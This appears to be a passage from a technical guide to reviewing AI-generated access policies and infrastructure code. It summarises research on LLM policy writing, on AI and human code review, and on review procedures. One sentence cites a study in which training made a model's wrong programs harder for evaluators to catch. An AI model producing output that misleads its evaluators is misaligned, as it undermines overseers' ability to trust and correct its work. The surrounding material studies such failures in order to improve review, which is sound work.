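The model of the system must also be complete. AWS's comparison covers two policy documents, but the job's actual access also depends on its other policies, the bucket's policy and any organisation-wide restrictions. A proof that one document is narrow enough doesn't rule out a broad grant in another. Someone else may also be able to act as the job, for example by changing the program it runs. In Batfish, a missing router configuration can hide a route that exists. For each proof, the reviewer should write down which policies and devices it included, so the gaps are visible.

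### Studies of access policies written by language models

Researchers have used the same kinds of comparison to measure how well language models write access policies. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) compares each decision of a generated rule set with a reference and reports precision separately from accuracy. Precision is the share of requests permitted by the generated rules that the reference also permits. The two measures can differ greatly. If 20 of 1,000 possible requests should succeed, and a policy allows those 20 and another 20, its accuracy is 98% but its precision is 50%.

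Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write AWS policies. In one experiment, they gave it 100 lists of 35 to 180 requests, with each request marked as allowed or denied. All the resulting policies were well formed, but on average they decided only 84% of the listed requests correctly. Each list included the correct decision for every request in it, so missing information can't explain the errors.

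They also took 47 existing policies, 40 of them from AWS user forums, and had an engineer describe each one in ordinary language. GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description, and a solver compared it with the original. Usually, each policy allowed some requests that the other didn't, and the researchers found the generated policies too broad when they read them. A stricter notation, with lines such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, produced closer matches in most cases. GPT-4 is now very old, but a better model couldn't have recovered the details that the loose descriptions left out.

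The PolicySummarizer paper avoided that problem by having each model write its own description. A model explained one of 587 AWS policies in words, then rebuilt the policy from that explanation alone. Models without a reasoning mode produced an equivalent policy between 15% and 46% of the time. Most reasoning models did so between 86% and 94% of the time, although a Claude model did much worse. When the same reasoning models were shown a policy and had to predict whether it would allow particular requests, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time. Half of the requests were allowed, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A detailed explanation can restate a policy almost line by line, which may be why rebuilding the policy was easier than working out what it does.

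AutoCedar adds a solver to the writing process. It works on policies in Cedar as follows:

1. A model breaks the written requirements into small conditions, and a person or another model approves each one.
2. From the approved conditions, AutoCedar calculates a floor, which is the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, beyond which it must refuse everything. It then fixes both.
3. A model writes the policy.
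4. A solver compares the policy with the floor and the ceiling. If it finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample and tries again, but it can't change the limits.

On 200 cases with a reference policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar's loop ends only when a policy meets the limits set for it, so in most of the other 22 cases those limits were presumably wrong or too loose.

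Reparo, published in October 2026, starts without written requirements. Mostofa and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the code, comments and documentation of 228 GitHub projects, but hid the developers' policy files. The models wrote access policies and repaired them using the validators' error messages. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, used the same material to write test requests with expected answers, and the researchers ran these against the policies.

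| Policy language | Valid after repair | Decisions that matched the expected answer | Sampled test requests that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2% to 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1% to 100% | 82.0% to 86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99.0% to 100% | 76.3% to 80.2% | 91.5% |

Almost every policy was valid, but in Rego about one decision in five differed from the expected one. Wrong test requests can't explain all of these mismatches, since people rejected fewer than one in ten of the sampled requests. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to complexity. Four in five of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

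The percentages may overstate how good the policies are. A model rechecked a test only when it disagreed with the policy, so a test that was wrong in the same way as the policy would have stayed in. Mostofa and colleagues also acknowledge that the policies and the tests could share errors because they came from the same material. Neither model's test requests exercised more than about 70% of the rules in the Cedar policies.

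Mostofa and colleagues also compared the generated policies with the developers' own, though only for Cedar. In 20 projects whose policies were entirely valid, Claude's policies gave the same result as the developers' on 86.5% of 1,450 requests, and DeepSeek's did on 83.9%. When the researchers added projects where only some of the developers' statements were valid, agreement fell to about 76% of 3,120 requests. They give this broader comparison less weight because leaving out the invalid statements can change what a policy allows. Both comparisons used sampled requests, without a solver, so they don't show how many of the generated policies were more permissive than the originals.

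In a photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let a single user, JoePublic, view a certain album. The generated policy let every logged-in user view it, yet it matched the expected answer on all 16 test requests. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a sensible generalisation, and the user's name suggests that they may be right. But if the developers meant only one person, the new policy wrongly opens the album to every logged-in user, and tests written from the same files did not detect this. A solver would have found the difference immediately, but someone who knew the album's purpose would still have had to decide which policy was correct.

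## Using an AI model as reviewer

A reviewer can also ask an AI model to look for mistakes in a generated file. The model can read the written requirement along with the file, which a scanner can't do, and nobody has to turn the requirement into a formula first, as they would for a solver. But the model's answer isn't a proof, and the model may be the same one that made the mistake.

### Why a model can catch its own mistakes, and why it can miss them

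When a model writes a firewall rule for SSH, it may choose `0.0.0.0/0` as the source address because that value is common in published code. When it reviews the rule, it has to work out who the existing address lets in. Many tutorials explain that `0.0.0.0/0` means everyone and warn against it for SSH, so the same model can write the rule and then criticise it. During review, the model also sees the finished file, including lines that did not exist when it wrote the earlier ones.

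Other causes of error affect both writing and reviewing. A model that has learned to treat `s3:*Object` as "read and write" will probably also overlook the permission to delete when it reviews the policy. If nobody has given the model the office address, it can't recognise a wrong one any better than it could supply the right one.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents, but acknowledges that a model family may fail to flag the weaknesses it tends to produce. Using another developer's model as the reviewer may not fully solve this. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each write the same three office scripts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, then reviewed all nine scripts. Of the 17 kinds of weakness it reported, nine appeared in scripts from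 all three assistants.

### Faults that models recognised in their own code

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested whether models recognise faults they have just produced. To measure how often the faults occur, the researchers first gave seven models 500 programming requests each, on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and user input handling. Their own detector, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. This rate doesn't apply to code in general, because all the requests involved code where security mistakes are easy to make.

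COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and then, where it can, uses a solver to find an input that triggers the fault. A typical example is this line of C, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 2³², so if `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 4. The program reserves room for one number, then writes more than a billion, running into the memory that follows. The solver found triggering inputs for 1,055 findings, and Blain and Noiseux call these findings formally proven.

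These proofs depend on the detector's assumptions. On a 64-bit system, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, and the same `n` causes no overflow. The solver also doesn't prove that an attacker could choose `n`. Blain and Noiseux built demonstrations for seven selected findings, and six of them worked.

For the self-review, Blain and Noiseux used an earlier set of 250 programs from five models. The solver had proven faults in 90 of these programs, mostly integer overflows in C. They sent 89 of the 90 back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review (the request for the remaining program timed out). The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, or 78.7%. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own faulty programs, while GPT-4o identified 12 of 18.

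On the same set of requests, telling the models to follow security best practices while writing had reduced the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The models seem to use knowledge in a separate review that a general instruction doesn't lead them to use while writing. However, all 89 programs were faulty, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, and the experiment can't show how often these models raise false alarms.

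Blain and Noiseux also ran six ordinary analysis tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL. Together, these missed 88 of the 90 proven faults (97.8%) and caught the other two only because the programs also used a different dangerous function. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT, so they have a commercial interest in this result. The comparison's design also favours COBALT, because it includes only faults that COBALT had already proven and so excludes any that CodeQL catches and COBALT misses. Integer overflows have no close equivalent in a permission policy, so the 97.8% miss rate is weak evidence about configuration scanners such as Checkov.

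### False alarms and real vulnerabilities

Newer models raise many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for leading general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all samples as vulnerable. The specialised security model tested had the lowest false-positive rate, 9.7%, but the paper argues for using such models, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) also found that a substantial share of the problems open-source models reported were false.

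Suppose a batch of files contains 90 security decisions and 30 are wrong, matching the starting estimate of one in three. Suppose also that the model catches 79% of the wrong ones, as in the self-review experiment.

| False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Share of flags that are real | Wrong decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 24 | 9 | 73% | 6 |
| 46% | 24 | 28 | 46% | 6 |

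At the lower rate, the model leaves 57 decisions unflagged, and 6 of those are wrong. The risk that an unflagged decision is wrong falls from one in three to about one in ten. That reduction is useful, but the remaining risk is too high for a file that protects bank details.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested models on confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb's code. The method relies on a vulnerability being present just before its fix is merged and absent just after. In one test, a model reviewed the change that had introduced the vulnerability. In the other, it searched the whole repository as it stood before the fix. A second model judged whether the reviewer's findings would have addressed the known vulnerability.

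GPT-5.5 had the highest discovery rate on the 40 changes, at 57% (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest on the 49 repositories, at 69% (56% to 81%). These tests are more realistic than short programs with familiar weaknesses, and they suggest that a leading model misses a third or more of the vulnerabilities that matter to a company. But discovery rates don't count false alarms, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri excluded vulnerabilities whose fix lay outside the application code, which probably removed most configuration errors.

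A team could use the same method on its own configurations by giving the model the version of a file from just before a past security fix and, separately, the version from just after. The first tests whether the model finds the fault, and the second tests whether it still reports a problem after the fix.

### Detecting faults in infrastructure code

Firouzi and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the older models from their generation experiment, to detect weaknesses in Ansible and Puppet files. They looked for nine kinds of weakness, such as passwords written into a file and services open to every network. The files contained eight of the nine. In a general prompt, the researchers asked the model to act as a security expert and analyse the code. In a step-by-step prompt, they told it to identify the infrastructure tool, list the weaknesses typical of that tool, and then check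 the code and comments for each one.

They used 169 insecure snippets from the forum Stack Overflow and 430 complete files from GitHub, 89 of them without a known weakness. Because the GitHub sample included these clean files, Firouzi and colleagues could also calculate F1, which combines the share of weaknesses found (recall, *R*) with the share of reports that were right (precision, *P*):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

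| Files and model | Found, general prompt | Found, step-by-step | F1, general prompt | F1, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, GPT-4o | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Stack Overflow, Gemini | 71% | 78% | – | – |
| GitHub, GPT-4o | 42% | about 90% | 58% | 89% |
| GitHub, Gemini | 51% | 67% | 66% | 74% |

(The "about 90%" combines the separate rates for Ansible and Puppet.)

With the general prompt, GPT-4o missed more than half of the weaknesses in complete files. It did much better with the step-by-step prompt, but mostly on two kinds of weakness that anyone looking for them can see in the text. Of roughly 160 extra detections, about 145 were passwords and other secrets written into the file, or comments that revealed unfinished work.

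The models did much worse at judging whether a program had more privilege than it needed. Only five of the Ansible files gave administrator rights by default. With the step-by-step prompt, each model found one of the five, and only 6.7% of GPT-4o's reports of this weakness and 5.6% of Gemini's were correct. Both models did better with the general prompt. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the difficulty makes sense because a model can't tell whether a program needs administrator rights without knowing what the program is for.

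Shaw compared an AI judge's ratings with those of three cloud-security practitioners. The ratings covered the benchmark's scenarios, not the files that models generated from them. The judge matched the experts' consensus exactly 94.4% of the time on whether a scenario contained something invented, and it was always within one point of them on whether the scenario was realistic. It matched them exactly only 27.8% of the time on whether the architecture made sense, which is close to chance.

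The experts agreed only slightly with each other about architecture, so the standard for evaluating the judge was uncertain. Shaw concludes that automated judges are usable for checking facts but not for assessing architecture. That seems a reasonable guide for reviewing configurations too, although the experiment didn't include any.

### The same model or a different one?

A different model might catch errors the first one misses, but it might also just be a better or worse reviewer overall. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), with five deliberate errors added to each. Two reviews by the same model in new conversations found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85 (56.7%).

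The two models found partly different errors. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment had a single author and used Korean texts with few security faults, so its percentages may not apply to access rules. Song also cites research by Kim and colleagues on over 350 models, in which more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

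In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm a reviewer can do. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewing model then read each solution without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
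|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The final result depended mostly on the reviewer. About 90% of programs were correct after Claude's review and about 84% after GPT-5.5's, whichever model had written them. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, so review by another company's model made the results worse. The programming problems weren't about security, and newer models may behave differently. A team should still put choosing the strongest reviewer it can test on its own files ahead of using a variety of models, and should ask the reviewer to report its findings rather than rewrite the file.

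### Whether the proposed fixes work

Firouzi and colleagues found that models usually gave general advice. On the GitHub files, GPT-4o offered corrected code in 15% of cases and Gemini in 5%. Current assistants readily write fixes, but they often fail.

One reported figure puts the success rate at 26% of more than 6,000 patches. It comes from Off-By-1 Labs at 1Password, a company best known for its password manager. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in Linux and Chrome. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the existing patch, 1Password classified the other 6,080:

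- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left it open, introduced a new one, or both.

The models received guidance of mixed accuracy. The rate of clean fixes rose to 31% when the guidance was verified and fell to 15% when it was wrong. 1Password chose vulnerabilities that needed changes in several places, and it acknowledges criticism that its test constraints may have held the models back. The 26% result therefore applies to difficult repairs under those conditions, and most configuration fixes are much simpler.

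Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, reports more favourable results in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The group tested ten combinations of coding tool and model on 63 crashes caused by vulnerabilities. Each combination had up to three attempts and received the error messages from failed ones. The best correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 (71%), compared with 33 for a 2025 set-up. But even for the best, human review found that about one in five patches that passed every automated check were wrong. Many of the wrong patches suppressed the crash without removing its cause.

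The same thing can happen with an access policy. Suppose a model reviews the reports policy from the previous section and finds that the job can read `reports-payroll/salaries.csv`. It could add a Deny statement for that file. The test that exposed the fault would then pass, but the wildcard in `reports*` would still give the job access to every other file in the payroll bucket. The right fix narrows the Allow statement to `reports/2026/*`. A proposed fix therefore needs the same full checks as any other revision.

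### A review that ends in a test

A useful review request for the reports policy could look like this, with the policy pasted below it:

```text
Requirement: the reports job may read files under reports/2026/
and may do nothing else. The same AWS account also contains a
bucket named reports-payroll.

1. List the actions and resources that the policy below allows.
2. Give one request that the requirement forbids and the policy
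   allows. Name the caller, the action, the full resource and the
   line responsible. If you find none, answer "none found".
Do not rewrite the policy.
```

The request includes the written requirement because a permission is excessive only in relation to what someone was supposed to have, and the policy alone doesn't show whether `reports*` is too broad. In Song's study, GPT-5.4 scored about the same with and without the original request, and the two weaker models scored slightly better without it. But many of the errors in Song's study were false statements or contradictions, which a reader can spot in the text itself.

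The material sent to the reviewing model should not include the generator's explanation. If the explanation describes the policy as "read-only access to this year's reports", the model may accept this description without working out what the wildcard covers. For the same reason, the reviewer can remove comments and descriptions from the copy sent for this check and have the model look at the comments separately. The review should also take place in a new conversation, though the direct evidence for this is limited. In Song's experiment, a new conversation gave only a slight and statistically insignificant advantage over a first review in the original one, but a second review in the original conversation did significantly worse than a review in a new one.

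Asking the model to name a specific request that the policy should deny but allows gives the reviewer a claim to test rather than an opinion. For this policy, a good answer is that the job can use `s3:GetObject` on `reports-payroll/salaries.csv`. The reviewer then runs that request as a negative test in the isolated environment. If AWS allows it, the fault is real. If AWS denies it, the model may have been wrong or the test environment may differ from the real one, and the reviewer should find out which before dismissing the finding.

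The test is necessary because models often propose examples that don't work. In Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, 12 models had to write tests that exposed known faults in contest programs. On average, 86% of their test inputs were valid, but only 61% of the tests exposed the fault. Tests that missed it also misled the models during repair, so an unconfirmed example can make the next fix worse.

Agreement among several models is no substitute for running the request. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular vulnerability. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

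When the model answers "none found", the reviewer has nothing to run to check that answer. The model may have missed a fault, so the reviewer still needs the negative tests written from the requirement and, where the tools support it, a policy proof.

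## Human review and the decision to approve

A person usually makes the final decision, with access to the scanner's findings, the test results and the AI review. That person may be the only one involved who knows what the configuration is for. Researchers have studied people who write code with an assistant and people who review generated code, but few of the studies counted the faults reviewers found.

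### Programmers with early assistants

Two user studies from 2022 seem to contradict each other. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people, mostly students, had up to two hours to complete five short security-related tasks. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 could not. Those with the assistant gave secure answers less often on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of them wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on every task, they rated their own answers as more secure than the others rated theirs.

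One task, which closely resembles an access rule, was to write a function that opens files only in the folder `/safedir`. The assistant's code often checked only that the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../payroll.csv` passes that check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads outside `/safedir`. Of the participants with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure function, compared with 29% of those without it. Assistant users who got it right trusted the assistant much less than those who got it wrong (average ratings of 1.5 and 4.0).

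*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. In the study, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C over two weeks, half of them with suggestions from a less powerful version of Codex. The assisted group's rate of critical security bugs was no more than 10% higher than the other group's. Within the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves, and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

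The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Perry and colleagues found the harm in Python and JavaScript tasks that depended on choosing a safe library or distrusting outside input, and the assistant often suggested the unsafe option. Sandoval and colleagues tested memory handling in C, and Perry and colleagues' single C task also gave mixed results. The students in the Sandoval study had two weeks and a set of tests. Their assistant offered short completions at the cursor instead of whole answers in a separate window, and neither study isolated these factors.

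The results are also closer than they look. When Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Sandoval and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of more than 10%, so their result doesn't show that there was no increase. The percentages are out of date, since both studies used versions of Codex, but the confidence of the people who wrote insecure answers is still a reason not to count an author's assurance that a file is secure as evidence.

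### How people review generated code

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that shows one form of it. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. Some worked unaided, and others started from a review by GPT-4.

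In a study by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews reported an average of 42% of the problems the researchers had planted in the code. The median developer found 50%, with or without a GPT-4 review. Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept most of its comments, focused on the lines it mentioned and found few other planted problems. They didn't save time either. When the researchers instead supplied a complete list of the problems and said a tool had produced it, developers usually reported all of them. Because developers followed the list whether or not it was complete, Tufano and colleagues advise reading the code before looking at the AI review. GPT-4 is old, and most of the planted problems made code harder to maintain rather than wrong, but a newer model's review could direct attention in the same way.

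Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label made the practitioners look at the code for longer, by up to 60% on a complex passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length, which suggests they weren't reading any more closely, although many said they were.

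In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers rate four pieces of code. Telling the engineers the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code as less secure when it appeared to come from a junior colleague. Almost all the engineers used AI themselves, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Neither this study nor the eye-tracking study measured whether the label changed how many faults people found.

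*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. That is a good reason to ask an assistant to simplify a complicated file before reviewing it.

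Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. In practice, reviewers may be less strict. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects, and found that reviewers often missed recurring weaknesses while rejecting other changes over minor issues. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". This is only one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made a model's wrong programs harder for evaluators to catch.

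The evidence on time pressure is weaker. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research linking hurried reviews and large changes to missed defects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on a study of pathology, not code review, for its evidence on automation bias under time pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue in reviewers of AI-written changes as subjects that still need controlled studies.

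None of these experiments used a security configuration, and no controlled study of people reviewing generated configurations seems to have been published. Shaw's benchmark is probably the closest, but its human raters did not look for faults in the files.

### A reading procedure

The following procedure is therefore untested as a whole. Its steps follow from the kinds of error that generated configurations contain. Suppose an assistant writes this policy for the two accountants who need to read files in the invoice store:

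```hcl
# Accountants: read-only access to invoices, office network only
resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "accountants" {
  role = aws_iam_role.accountants.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
      Condition = {
        IpAddress = { "aws:SourceIp" = var.office_ranges }
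      }
    }]
  })
}
```

1. Write down the expected access before opening the file. The written requirement supplies it, under the headings of the template described earlier. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants compared the code with the prompt instead, but a prompt shows only what someone asked for, and the request itself may be wrong.
2. List what the file grants, using the settings alone. This is harder than it sounds, as the user study of PolicySummarizer showed.
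3. Put the two lists side by side and mark every difference and every gap.

| | Expected | Granted by this file |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | Two accountants | Whoever can use the `accountants` role |
| Actions | Read | Read |
| Resources | Invoices outside the `payroll` folder | Every file in the bucket |
| Network paths | `203.0.113.0/24` | Whatever `office_ranges` contains |
| Data protection | Encrypted connections only | Not mentioned |

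The comparison shows that the accountants can read the payroll folder, which is definitely a fault. The reviewer can't tell from this file whether three other entries are correct.

4. Look for absent settings and find out their defaults. S3 accepts unencrypted connections unless a policy denies them, so unless the bucket's own policy does that, the requirement fails.
5. Follow each reference to other files. Suppose `office_ranges` turns out to contain a second range, which belongs to the guest wireless network. Suppose too that the role's definition lets any user in the AWS account take on the role if that user's own policy permits it. The reviewer then has to find out which users have that permission.
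6. Ignore comments as evidence. The comment above says "invoices" and "office network only", and both statements are false.
7. Check where the tests came from. The assistant might have written a test in which an accountant opens `payroll/march.csv`, with success as the expected result. That test passes because the assistant misread the requirement in the same way both times. Someone who hasn't seen the file should write the tests, or at least the expected results, from the requirement.

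A list of steps doesn't guarantee careful reading. *Less is More* (2022) found that telling developers to focus on security helped them find vulnerabilities, but adding a security checklist brought no further improvement, even when the checklist matched the code exactly. A few developers read the checklist only after the review or ignored it. The procedure above requires written lists instead of ticked boxes, which makes it harder to skip a step unnoticed, but nobody has shown that this works better.

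### Matching the effort to the consequences

Reviewers can't give every change the same attention. As described earlier, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises increasing review, testing and approval with the risk. The risk depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the team could undo it. Closing a public bucket stops further downloads but doesn't recover copies people have already made. If a rule wrongly blocks engineers from a server, someone can usually restore their access in minutes.

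The length of a file is a poor guide to either. One line can expose every file in a bucket, and in Shaw's benchmark the shortest generated files did worst relative to human-written ones.

A team might use three levels of review:

- Light: the automatic checks pass, and one person confirms that the deployment preview matches the stated purpose.
- Standard: someone who didn't request the change also follows the reading procedure, and the team runs negative tests.
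- Strict: the team adds a second reviewer who knows the data, a policy proof where the tools support one, and a staged release.

| Change | Lines changed | If it is wrong | Can the team undo the harm? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a test environment with invented data in a separate account | 300 | The company wastes money | Yes | Light |
| Narrow the SSH rule from the office range to one address inside it | 1 | Engineers can't log in | Yes | Light |
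| Let the reports job also read `reports/2025/` | 1 | The job sees internal reports it doesn't need | Partly, because copies may remain | Standard |
| Open the invoice bucket to everyone so that a supplier can read one file | 1 | Strangers can download bank details | No | Strict |
| Schedule the deletion of an old encryption key | 1 | Files that depend on the key become unreadable | Only during the waiting period | Strict |

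A strict review of the fourth change should end in rejection, because the supplier needs access to only one file.

The reviewer should set the review level from the deployment preview, because an assistant's description may leave out the most important line. Simple triggers also help, such as requiring at least a standard review for any change that adds a wildcard or a public address, removes a Deny statement, or turns off a log. A light review is appropriate for the test environment only if it is isolated, so the reviewer has to confirm that it has no route to live systems.

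Professional developers who took part in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) also designed a three-level workflow for generated changes that cover several files. The researchers then showed survey respondents an animated demonstration of it. The survey can show whether developers like the idea, but not whether the workflow catches more faults.

Splitting a large change into smaller ones makes each easier to read, but rules in separate files can cancel each other out, so someone still has to check the combined result.

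### How many faults remain?

Teams often combine several imperfect checks. Suppose 40 of 100 generated changes are faulty. A scanner catches half of the faulty ones, an AI reviewer catches 70% of the rest, and a person catches half of what remains. (All the rates in this calculation are invented.) The number left is:

40 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 3

The scanner leaves 20 faults, the AI reviewer 6 and the person 3. This assumes each check does as well on the faults earlier checks missed as on faults in general. Often it won't, because the faults a scanner misses tend to be the difficult ones.

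Now suppose that 20 of the faults are visible in the file, such as an SSH port open to everyone, and the other 20 depend on information from elsewhere, such as who may read a folder. The table keeps the average catch rates at 50%, 70% and 50%:

| Fault | Number | Scanner catches | AI reviewer catches | Person catches | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the file | 20 | 90% | 95% | 80% | 0.02 |
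| Depends on other information | 20 | 10% | 45% | 20% | 7.92 |
| All faults | 40 | 50% | 70% | 50% | 7.94 |

About 8 faults now remain instead of 3, although no check has become worse on average. Nearly all of these faults depend on information outside the file.

Tufano and colleagues' results show a similar shortfall. GPT-4 reported 42% of the planted problems, and unaided developers found about 50%. If the two checks had been independent, together they would have found roughly 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). Developers who had GPT-4's review found only about 50%, partly because they searched less widely, so the order of the checks matters.

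The table also suggests that a clear written requirement could help more than a second scanner. Adding a scanner with the same catch rates would reduce the remaining faults from about 8 to about 7. Giving the person a clear requirement might raise their catch rate on the second kind of fault from 20% to 60%, which would leave about 4.

### The cost of false alarms

The other 60 changes are correct, but the checks will flag some of them anyway. Suppose the scanner flags 18, the AI reviewer 15 and the person 3. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, all 36 take 12 hours per 100 changes.

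Whether a check is worth that time depends on what it catches that the others miss. Without the AI reviewer, about 15 faults would remain instead of 8. Its 15 false alarms take 5 hours to investigate, or about 45 minutes for each extra fault caught. If the second scanner raised 18 false alarms, they would take 6 hours to investigate, and the scanner would catch less than one extra fault. That might still be worthwhile for a change that could expose bank details, but it would not be for a test environment.

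False alarms can also lead people to dismiss real ones. The three checks caught about 32 faults. If the team wrongly dismisses one in ten of those and no later check catches them, about 11 faults remain instead of 8. A team that ignores its scanner's warnings may do better with fewer rules, if it takes the remaining warnings seriously.

### Measuring a team's own rates

A team can replace the invented rates with its own by planting faults in a sample of changes:

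1. Collect 40 past changes that the team has good reason to trust, and plant one fault in each of 20. The team's own past mistakes are the best source. Tufano and colleagues avoided faults that crash a program because they are too easy to find, and for the same reason a planted fault should pass the validator.
2. Keep the copies where nobody can deploy them by accident.
3. Give all 40 to the scanner, the AI reviewer and the human reviewers separately. If a person sees the AI review first, the team can't tell what that person would have found alone.
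4. Count a fault as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. Some of Butler and colleagues' participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers made one comment compulsory partway through. A compulsory comment may have nothing to do with the fault.
5. Investigate each alarm on the 20 unaltered changes before calling it false, because it may have exposed a real fault that everyone missed.

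Suppose the scanner and the human reviewer each catch 10 of the 20 faults. If their misses were independent, about 5 faults (25%) would get past both. If 8 faults (40%) get past both, the scanner and the reviewer tend to miss the same ones. Those 8 are worth studying one by one to learn what kind of check the team lacks.

Twenty faults give only a rough estimate: if reviewers catch 10, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 30% to 70%. Repeating the exercise every few months narrows it. Reviewers should agree to the exercise beforehand, but if they know which changes belong to it, they will probably read those more carefully than usual and make the results look too good. Mixing the planted changes into the ordinary queue reduces this problem, but requires an automatic block to prevent their release.

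### What an approval should record

An approval is useful later only if it shows what the reviewer approved and on what grounds. For a corrected version of the accountants' policy, the record might look like this:

```text
Change:        accountants' access to invoices, version 4f2a91c
Requirement:   invoice store, version 3, agreed with finance
Written by:    coding assistant; submitted by R. Osei
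Access given:  two accountants may read invoices outside payroll,
               from 203.0.113.0/24, over encrypted connections
Checks passed: preview, scan, policy proof, six negative tests
Not checked:   organisation-wide restrictions
Risks taken:   none
To undo:       restore version 88c01de
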